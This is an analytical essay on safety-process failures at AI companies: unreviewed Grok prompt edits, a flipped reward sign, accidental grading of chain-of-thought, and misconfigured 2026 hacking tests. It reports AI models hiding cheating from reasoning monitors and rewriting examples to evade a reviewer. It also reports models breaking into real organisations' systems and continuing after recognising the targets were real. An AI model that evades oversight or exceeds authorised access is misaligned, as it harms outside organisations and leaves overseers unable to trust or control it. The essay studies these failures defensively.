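It is hard to decide how much weight to give experts' unease when nobody can yet explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about eight in ten of the faulty updates and three in ten of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so a little less than a quarter of the updates that worried them would have a serious fault. That is too weak a reason to cancel an update but a good reason to delay it while somebody finds out what is bothering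 the testers. OpenAI described its choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have shown the new version to a few hundred volunteers and read what they wrote. Ordinary users took about two days to identify what the testers had noticed, so the delay could have been short.

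## xAI's chatbot changes that bypassed review in 2025

Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok twice in early 2025 without proper approval, whereas OpenAI's staff ran all their usual checks on the April 2025 update. A third change to Grok, in July, led it to post antisemitic messages. That change reached the product by a route that xAI's new safeguards may not have covered. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from xAI's statements and its staff's posts. Outsiders could see what Grok wrote and some of its instructions, but not how a change had got into the product.

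### How one line changes a chatbot

All three changes affected Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions. Anyone with access can edit the prompt in seconds, and the new text can take effect with the next reply, whereas changing the model itself requires further training and another round of testing. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update.

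The model receives the same instructions whatever the user asks, so a line meant for one subject can affect answers about others. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". Users of X, Musk's social network, can also tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly.

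The system prompt is also one of xAI's safeguards. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes using system prompts to make its models refuse dangerous requests and to tell them not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompt without review can therefore weaken those protections, deliberately or by accident.

### February and the employee who wanted to help

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on 23 February that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".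 He also said Musk had not been involved.

According to eWeek, Babuschkin added that code reviewers had missed the change, which seems slightly at odds with the employee asking nobody. A reviewer may have approved a batch of changes without noticing this line, much as the nurses in Copenhagen ticked steps that nobody had done. Or the employee may have put the line into the live product without the reviewers ever seeing it. The first would call for more careful reviewing, and the second for a way to stop unreviewed changes.

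Babuschkin's explanation was mostly about the employee, but a rule that new recruits follow only after absorbing the company's culture does little to prevent their mistakes. The employee had apparently seen hostile posts about Musk and Trump and thought the line would help. That may have been overconfidence, but nobody outside the company knows what the employee considered or how sure they were.

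Users could find the line because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt. That openness worked as a safeguard only after the change had gone live.

### The South Africa posts in May

Less than three months later, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made another such change, to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. When a user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, it discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

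Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected answers to unrelated questions. The February line had made the chatbot leave something out, so users had to ask the right question to find it. If the May change had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

The next day xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's policies. The statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, said that xAI's "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review. People were suspicious because Musk had been promoting the claim about South Africa at around the same time, but the timing does not show who made the change.

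xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could check every change.
- Extra checks would ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would monitor Grok's answers round the clock.

### Sixteen hours in July

In early July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The company had also edited the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one trope popular with neo-Nazis over 100 times in an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), signed by sixteen members of Congress.

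xAI apologised late that Friday and published an account of the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a private website, *Groks instructies*, has a fuller copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model and helps to prepare what it receives. The language model itself did not change. But the update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that the company had retired.

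Engineers then ran ablations, removing one part of the system to see whether the fault disappeared, and blamed three instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, a bot following those instructions tended to join in.

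xAI switched the bot off at 3.13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the old instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the fault had gone.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called this explanation a flimsy excuse and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published before xAI gave its explanation, had linked the posts to the edit to the published prompt. The timing doesn't settle the cause, because accounts differ on when xAI made the edit. Hansen dated it to Monday 7 July, the day of the code update, whereas NPR and Czopek placed it over the weekend before, which would fit xAI's explanation slightly better. Experiments like xAI's could settle the cause,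 but the company gave no results that others could check. Both changes may have contributed, since the old lines and the new ones pushed Grok in much the same direction. After the incident, xAI kept the instruction about politically incorrect claims but limited it to claims that Grok could support with strong evidence.

### Could the May remedies have caught it?

Publishing the prompts would not have exposed the old instructions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and did not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the prompt on GitHub was not necessarily the one Grok received. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically as it went live.

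The table sets each of the May remedies against xAI's account of July.

| Remedy promised in May | What it can catch | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the prompts | A worrying line in the public copy, if somebody reads it | The old instructions were not in the public copy |
| No prompt changes without review | An employee's edit to the prompt itself | The instructions came in through a change to other code |
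| Round-the-clock monitoring | Bad replies that Grok has already posted | Staff noticed on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off that afternoon |

xAI's account leaves open whether anyone reviewed the upstream change. Even a careful reviewer might have missed the problem if the update only reactivated old code, because the offending sentences might not have appeared among the lines that had changed.

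The monitoring probably helped by limiting how long Grok kept posting. But even if staff noticed the problem as late as noon, more than three hours passed before they switched the bot off. Round-the-clock monitoring helps much less if the person on duty at night can't stop the product, and xAI did not say who could.

xAI also had tests that might have caught the fault before release. Before connecting a new model to the X bot, it tests the combination on simulated users with a range of personalities. The July update did not involve a new model, so it may not have triggered these tests. If xAI did run them, they missed a fault that appeared within hours of ordinary use.

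### A rule on paper and a rule in the software

At least three readings fit these episodes, and more than one may be right.

On the first reading, xAI had a rule but nothing that enforced it. Software teams commonly ask a colleague to read and approve a change before it goes live. If this is only a policy, an engineer with the right access can skip it, perhaps with good intentions. Software can enforce the rule by having the server reject the change until a second person approves it from their own account, which is a fixed lock of the kind the 2012 argument favours. This reading fits the May change best, since an employee could evidently get around the review, and it may fit the February one. However, "circumvented" could also mean that a lock existed and someone with special access bypassed it.

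Requiring a second person to approve every prompt change could prolong an emergency, because editing the prompt is the quickest way to correct a misbehaving chatbot. OpenAI edited its chatbot's prompt for this reason on the Sunday night after its April release. One compromise would let a single person on duty restore the last approved version or switch the bot off, but require a second person to approve any new text. That would have been enough to undo the February and May changes. In July it would have helped only if staff had realised that the code update was the cause, or had switched the bot off before they knew that.

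On the second reading, xAI did enforce its rule after May, but only for changes to the prompt file. Text can also reach the model from other sources that a lock on the file doesn't cover, such as code that adds instructions and the posts the bot is answering. If xAI's account is accurate, this is the best explanation of what happened in July, and the May remedy would have rested on the mistaken assumption that instructions could change only when somebody edited the prompt.

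A check would work better at the last point before the standing instructions reach the model. Software there could compare them with the current approved version and refuse to run the bot if they differed. Accepting any approved version would not be enough, because xAI had presumably approved the retired instructions at some point. The check could not judge whether the approved text was wise, so if the edit to the published prompt caused the July posts, even a perfect check would have let it through.

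The third reading is that xAI put speed ahead of care. It released its next model, Grok 4, the day after it switched off the bot. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came without the public safety document that other leading companies usually provide, although xAI said it had tested the model internally. A rushed company might well put off building locks, so haste could also explain the other two readings. But haste can explain almost any failure, and the missing document doesn't show that xAI skipped the tests.

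Some critics doubt that these were accidents. "Three (escalating) times is enemy action", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No Grok No*. Someone made the February and May changes on purpose, but there is no public evidence that xAI's leaders ordered them, and the company described both as breaches of its values. If leaders had ordered them, requiring two people to approve each change would have made little difference, because the leaders could have told two people to approve it.

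### What is known about xAI's controls since then

In their letter of 21 July 2025, the members of Congress asked which checks xAI had actually put in place after May. Public evidence since then provides only a partial answer.

xAI has become more open about its prompts. When it adjusted Grok 4's instructions in mid-July, Willison (2025) could link to the exact changes in the public copy. One added line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published the full text of its prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. The collection was still online about a year after xAI created it, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing of open software. These sources don't establish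 whether the public copy now updates automatically.

Less is known about enforcement. After July, xAI reported adding "pre-release processes" for the X bot but did not describe them. Its safety framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, makes people responsible for particular risks, provides for regular audits and lets staff report breaches anonymously. It also lists monitoring public comments on X as a way to spot serious incidents. It does not specify who must approve changes to a system prompt or whether software blocks unapproved ones.

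The most detailed claims from inside the company come from a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now heads the non-profit Center for AI Safety. He sued in June 2026 over his dismissal the previous September. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that Musk wanted proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. Financial Express's *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that the complaint also alleges that Ba would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and that Musk had to intervene. If true, this would support the third reading and mean that an instruction from the top was not enough to get the tests done. But these are one side's allegations, and neither company had commented when the reports appeared.

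In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The case is about what Grok would produce for users, not unapproved edits to its prompt. If the state proves that the company ignored its staff's warnings, preventing unapproved edits would not have fixed that failure.

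## Training mistakes that broke the developers' own rules

The fault that xAI introduced in July 2025 was publicly visible within hours because it showed in Grok's posts. A mistake in training code can stay hidden for much longer, because the code runs inside the company, where users can't see it, and the finished model may seem normal.

### A reward with the wrong sign

An early mistake of this kind was easy to see once anybody looked. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a second model to predict their choices. GPT-2 then practised on about two million passages, with this reward for each one:

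R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted human score. The other term, weighted by β, is a penalty that compares the probability the tuned model gives a text (π) with the probability the original model gave it (ρ). The penalty stops the model from drifting away from ordinary English as training raises its score.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The net effect was that the model still kept close to ordinary English while seeking the lowest score it could get:

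−r − β log(π/ρ)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", a 2019 OpenAI paper, describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured text people would rate poorly. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

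This was a simple mistake. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a remedy based on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which a worker can pull when something goes wrong. With an equivalent, any labeller who saw the model's output could have stopped the run. An automatic alarm might also have worked, though someone would have had to set it up beforehand. In runs with continuous labelling, the system regularly asked labellers to compare the tuned model's text with the original's, and a tuned model that kept losing badly would have been a clear signal.

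### Why graders should not read the reasoning

Newer models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than watching only what a model does, but researchers across the industry worry that changes in training could easily spoil it.

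One such mistake is to let graders see the model's reasoning. A grader is the program or AI model that scores each attempt during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can't repair a piece of software and writes in its reasoning that it will fake the result. A grader that sees only the result may give it full marks. A grader that also sees the reasoning will mark the attempt down, which looks like an improvement. But the model can now raise its score either by giving up the trick or by no longer mentioning it. If training teaches it to stop mentioning the trick, the model still cheats, and the developers can no longer see this in its reasoning.

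Some companies have a rule against grading a model's chain of thought. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the reasoning.

### The breaches that companies have disclosed

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported breaking this rule by accident. The table draws on their disclosures and on two commentaries by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

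| Models | Share of training affected | Cause | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Redwood gives no figure | Apparently unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it | Anthropic's risk report, with METR helping to clear the matter up |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end | A technical error | Anthropic's safety report on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Another technical error, which let reward code read the reasoning | Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview |
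| Recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some graders had access to the reasoning | An automated scan of OpenAI's past training |

The Opus 4 case was a different kind of mistake from the others, because no check can enforce a rule against graders reading the model's reasoning if the company hasn't clearly adopted it.

The 8 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026. An episode is one attempt at a practice task, and the affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of tasks in science and mathematics. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, AI models that score answers. The error lasted through the training of at least three models, but Anthropic does not explain in its account how the error arose, who found it or when it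 began. The company also removed some text from that passage to protect its intellectual property.

Anthropic may not have fixed the problem immediately. Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, citing a later system card, reported that graders had also seen the model's reasoning in 7.8 per cent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and in far fewer for Opus 4.8.

### How much damage did it do?

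Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where models must carry out a side task without being noticed, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the rate could have risen without the error.

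The later models allow a rough comparison. According to the same readers' comments, the drop in graded reasoning between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 made no significant difference to success on the hidden-task test. But Opus 4.8 had less control over the content of its reasoning than other recent Anthropic models, which helps monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 calls the model's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior".

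Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* summarises and assesses further evidence that OpenAI has published on the effect. OpenAI found that a grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. A score for how easily a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

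Redwood estimates that this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The remaining worry is about rare events. For example, the model might have mentioned a troubling goal in 1 in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader might have marked it down only in those. Because 1.5 per cent of attempts used the faulty grader, that would be 1.5 in 100,000 of all attempts. (Redwood's text mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher.) The model might then learn to stop mentioning such goals, while average scores would hardly change. Redwood puts the chance of this at perhaps 3 per cent and adds that OpenAI's staff may have read enough of the attempts to rule it out.

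Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning it does as a commercial secret. Even a tiny fraction of a huge training run may involve more training than most experiments on this problem have used. Redwood judged the disclosure reasonable if one trusts OpenAI to have reported the evidence fairly, but otherwise unconvincing.

### What the repetition says about the process

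Anthropic has drawn more criticism for repeating such errors than for any one of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its development process after the small error in Opus 4.6 so that it could not happen again. Redwood takes the 8 per cent figure to apply to Opus 4.6 as well. If so, Anthropic reported an error that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, while another at least 800 times as large went unreported in the same model's training.

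Redwood's explanation, which it labels wild speculation, is that many teams were probably building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. It estimates that a few hours' work would have exposed the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check on new tasks. One reader called this a solved problem, since software teams routinely write tests that run automatically before a change goes live.

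These estimates are made with hindsight, and Anthropic's staff had many other possible faults to consider at the time. But this excuses the mistake less than it usually would, because Anthropic had already set the rule and reported a breach of it.

A second reader offered another defence, arguing that the leak didn't matter because, for a task such as filling in a spreadsheet, the grader checks whether the result is right and doesn't need the reasoning. Others replied that an AI grader with general instructions about good conduct could well mark down a model that announced it was going to cheat. Anthropic itself says that showing the reasoning to reward code would have applied "some supervision" to it, which supports the reply at least in part.

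Redwood also grants that Anthropic relied little on the readability of its models' reasoning when it argued that they were safe, and doesn't treat these errors as typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in its April report that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes did not pose significant risks at the current level, but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

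The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training away from the reasoning, but OpenAI later discovered that it had not fully done so, which makes the comparison between companies less clear. As with the Air Force's list of nuclear incidents, the number of breaches a company discloses is a poor measure of how careful it is.

### Scanning the training automatically

OpenAI found its breach with a system that automatically detects when training has graded a model's reasoning. It ran the system on past training runs, so it learned of the breach only after training the affected models. If staff run the same system on new training runs, it could detect a breach in time to correct it.

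A scan like this can show whether the grader received text that it should not have. When it is hard to trace what the grader received, Redwood suggests taking a random sample of attempts, changing only the reasoning in each, and running the grader again. If the scores change by more than they would between two identical runs, the grader is reading the reasoning.

Anthropic's automated scans have mostly looked for training tasks that reward the wrong behaviour, and for models that exploit them, rather than for breaches of its own training rules. Before training Mythos Preview, it checked its tasks and fixed numerous problems, but it says some faulty tasks got through. During training, another automated system reviewed the model's attempts. In a test on known examples of models cheating to earn reward, a key component of this system flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough that staff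 would have treated them as a severe issue. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview repeatedly rewrite some of the examples to avoid detection, using the reviewer's reasoning as a guide, and about 40 per cent dropped below that level. The company calls this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the reviewer.

Judging whether an attempt was dishonest takes a trained reviewer model, which will sometimes be wrong. But whether a grader can read the reasoning depends mostly on the software, so a fixed rule in the software would be enough to prevent it. A company could have its software remove the reasoning from everything sent to a grader and require approval for any exception.

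### Too many episodes to read

People can still find large faults by reading a sample. Redwood suggests that somebody inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is tiny:

0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002

The inspector would have to know that visible reasoning was a fault, which is why Redwood stresses clear communication. The same inspection would find a fault that affects 1 episode in 10,000 only about 1 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such episode, an inspector would need to read about 30,000 episodes. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Inspecting the end of training more closely would help catch an error like the small one in Opus 4.6, but only if staff guessed in advance where to look.

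People cannot read every attempt a model makes in training. GPT-2's practice passages in 2019 were only a few dozen words long, yet one person spending ten seconds on each of the two million would have needed over 5,500 hours. Modern models produce far longer attempts. A single one could be 10,000 lines of complex code, and OpenAI has described it as impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review that much code from a superior programmer. The 2012 argument for automation is strong for this step, since only a machine can check every episode. People are still needed to decide what the machine looks for and to read a sample for faults that nobody has thought of.

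Even a perfect scan would only ensure that developers followed the rule, not that models reasoned honestly. Models sometimes do part of their reasoning in the answer, where graders are supposed to look. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this has shaped the reasoning of Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposures did. Training on answers alone can also change the reasoning. One experiment in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning, which was not penalised. Redwood's review reports such spillover from other training.

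New models can also inherit habits from old ones. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Because training can affect a model's reasoning in these other ways, Redwood warns companies and activists against focusing too much on the ban on grading reasoning.

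## The misconfigured security tests of 2026

A wrong setting in a test environment in 2026 affected outsiders, unlike the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, which affected only the companies' own models. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests because an internet connection that should have been closed was open. All four companies used the same contractor for these tests, Irregular, an Israeli firm of about 50 people.

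The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, a common way to train and assess security experts. A model receives a fictional scenario, such as a made-up company, and must break into simulated computers to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers run these exercises before release to learn how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, so Anthropic and OpenAI let their models take part without all the usual safeguards against misuse. This is reasonable only if the model cannot reach real systems during the exercise.

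In the worst case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude got into an outside company's live database. In another, harmful code that Claude had written ran on 15 real systems. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, an OpenAI model broke into a real website, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems.

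### Who was meant to close the connection

Irregular built the test environments and was responsible for isolating them. For its tests, Anthropic wrote Claude's instructions, which said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have internet access. Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and technology chief, told the Israeli newspaper Globes that his company could not see Anthropic's instructions. If so, nobody at Irregular could have noticed that they contradicted the network settings.

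No published account says who was supposed to verify that the connection was closed. Anthropic says only that both companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, monitored the logs live, and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. As at Minot, each side may have assumed that the other had checked, but neither company has said so.

The companies also describe the mistake in two ways. Meta and OpenAI call it a "misconfiguration", which suggests a slip, where both sides wanted the connection closed but somebody set it wrongly. Anthropic also refers to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. A source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically run with internet access. If so, some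 of the people involved may have thought an open connection was normal.

The two descriptions call for different remedies. Testing the settings catches a slip, but a technician who believes the connection should be open will find it open and move on. Preventing that takes a written agreement between the two companies. Irregular's 14 August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, is consistent with both descriptions. It describes the open connection as unintentional, but also promises a clearer process for documenting and agreeing on the set-up of each test.

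Irregular made another mistake that mattered only because the connection was open. Its engineers gave the fictional company in one scenario a name that matched a real website, and models from several customers targeted the real site. The firm blames "human oversight". It says it normally checks for such clashes, that the site was not widely known, and that new websites can appear after it has designed a test. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and the firm never says which one applied.

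The customers have accepted different amounts of the blame. Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question the company's own part, including how it monitors its models and who authorises weaker safeguards during a test. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible.

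### Months without an alarm

The earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed any of the break-ins until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This separate incident prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own past tests two days later for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time.

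Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were against the same company. Irregular similarly reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that ordinary security software is little help in finding them, because a model doing its assigned task also looks like an attacker.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1 per cent of the runs at random. The chance of picking at least one of the six would have been:

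1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06

Testing the connection would have been far more effective, because an open connection exists from the start of the run and a simple program can check for it. A break-in appears in the transcript only if the model happens to attempt one.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the runs in the full review because there were so many, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, the January one, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

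Live monitoring can reveal a problem much sooner, as a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute began the test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and another company went beyond what it had authorised. On 28 July the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute detected the problem three days after the test started, compared with three months or more for the earliest of Irregular's incidents.

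### Human error and time pressure

At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reports. He said that the safeguards meant to isolate the tests "were not set up as they were intended" and that the models had not bypassed working safeguards. He called the repair "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day.

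Time pressure is a plausible cause of the original mistake. Irregular says customers usually want results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, and someone setting up that many tests so quickly could easily miss one setting. Deadlines are a weaker explanation for why the fault lasted for months. The repair took less than a day, so the hard part was noticing the fault, and nobody was required to check for it.

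Lahav also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since an error under pressure sounds more forgivable than a missing procedure. Irregular has published few technical details that could be used to check the explanation. According to The Record, Irregular's post-mortem contained no total count of incidents, no dates and no names of the people responsible for the repairs. In it, Irregular also claimed that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Irregular had told Google about its incidents in late July, but Google did not confirm them until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

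Overconfidence is possible too, but there is no public evidence of it, and relying on an experienced contractor is not in itself a bias.

### One fault behind several safeguards

Common-cause failures can make a series of safeguards much weaker than it looks. At Minot, for example, a mistaken belief weakened every later check.

Suppose a test has to pass three checks, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If the checks fail independently, a fault gets past all three this often:

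0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases one shared fault defeats all three checks, and that they work independently in the other 95 per cent:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 per cent

About fifty times as many faults get through, although each check still catches roughly nine in ten on its own. A fourth independent check of the same quality would lower the share that gets through only to 5.01 per cent, while halving the shared fault would lower it to 2.6 per cent. Looking for what the checks have in common is therefore better than adding another.

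The shared fault in the Irregular tests was the belief that the environment was sealed. That belief justified running the models without their usual safeguards, and presumably made it seem acceptable to review transcripts later and only in part. The models' instructions included the same false claim, so their own judgement, a possible last defence, was based on it. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

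The four companies also shared a contractor, Irregular. Lahav told Globes that Irregular runs a single operating environment across many settings, and that one configuration error let the models out. That is why competitors with separate safety teams had nearly the same accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any contractor has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. If the four companies used four unrelated contractors, the chance of at least one company being exposed would be about 19 per cent, and the chance of all four being exposed would be about 6 in a million. If they shared one contractor, the chance of any company being exposed would fall to 5 per cent, but all four would be exposed together. Sharing a contractor therefore makes accidents rarer but larger, while the average number of exposed companies stays the same.

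Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because any customer can find the fault. One did, and within days Irregular had repaired it and begun to tell the others. But four customers add no protection if they all trust the contractor to have closed the connection and none of them checks.

A shared cause can also make incidents harder to count. Irregular described the disclosures as the same underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". Woodward answered that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". For the organisations whose systems the models entered, the number of break-ins matters more than the number of causes. Irregular also traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents each took place in a different scenario, which fits better with Lahav's description of a single operating environment.

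Not all of that summer's accidents had this cause. ComplexDiscovery warns in an editor's note against treating them as one repeated failure, because the models that attacked Hugging Face got past a working barrier.

### Bad security or bad judgement

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that these were ordinary security failures, caused by faulty test environments rather than by models outsmarting the people running the tests, and that security standards that are years old would have prevented them. The article also raises the idea of a law on incident reporting. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring test logs properly seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services".

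The other view is that the models should have stopped when they saw evidence that their targets were real, and that some did not. In Anthropic's July account, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

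At first Anthropic was closer to the security view. It described the incidents as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped. It withdrew much of this in a later assessment, saying that it had been in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

Most of the new evidence came from re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts after changing what they could see. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little when given clearer signs that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the re-runs. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the scenario,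 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

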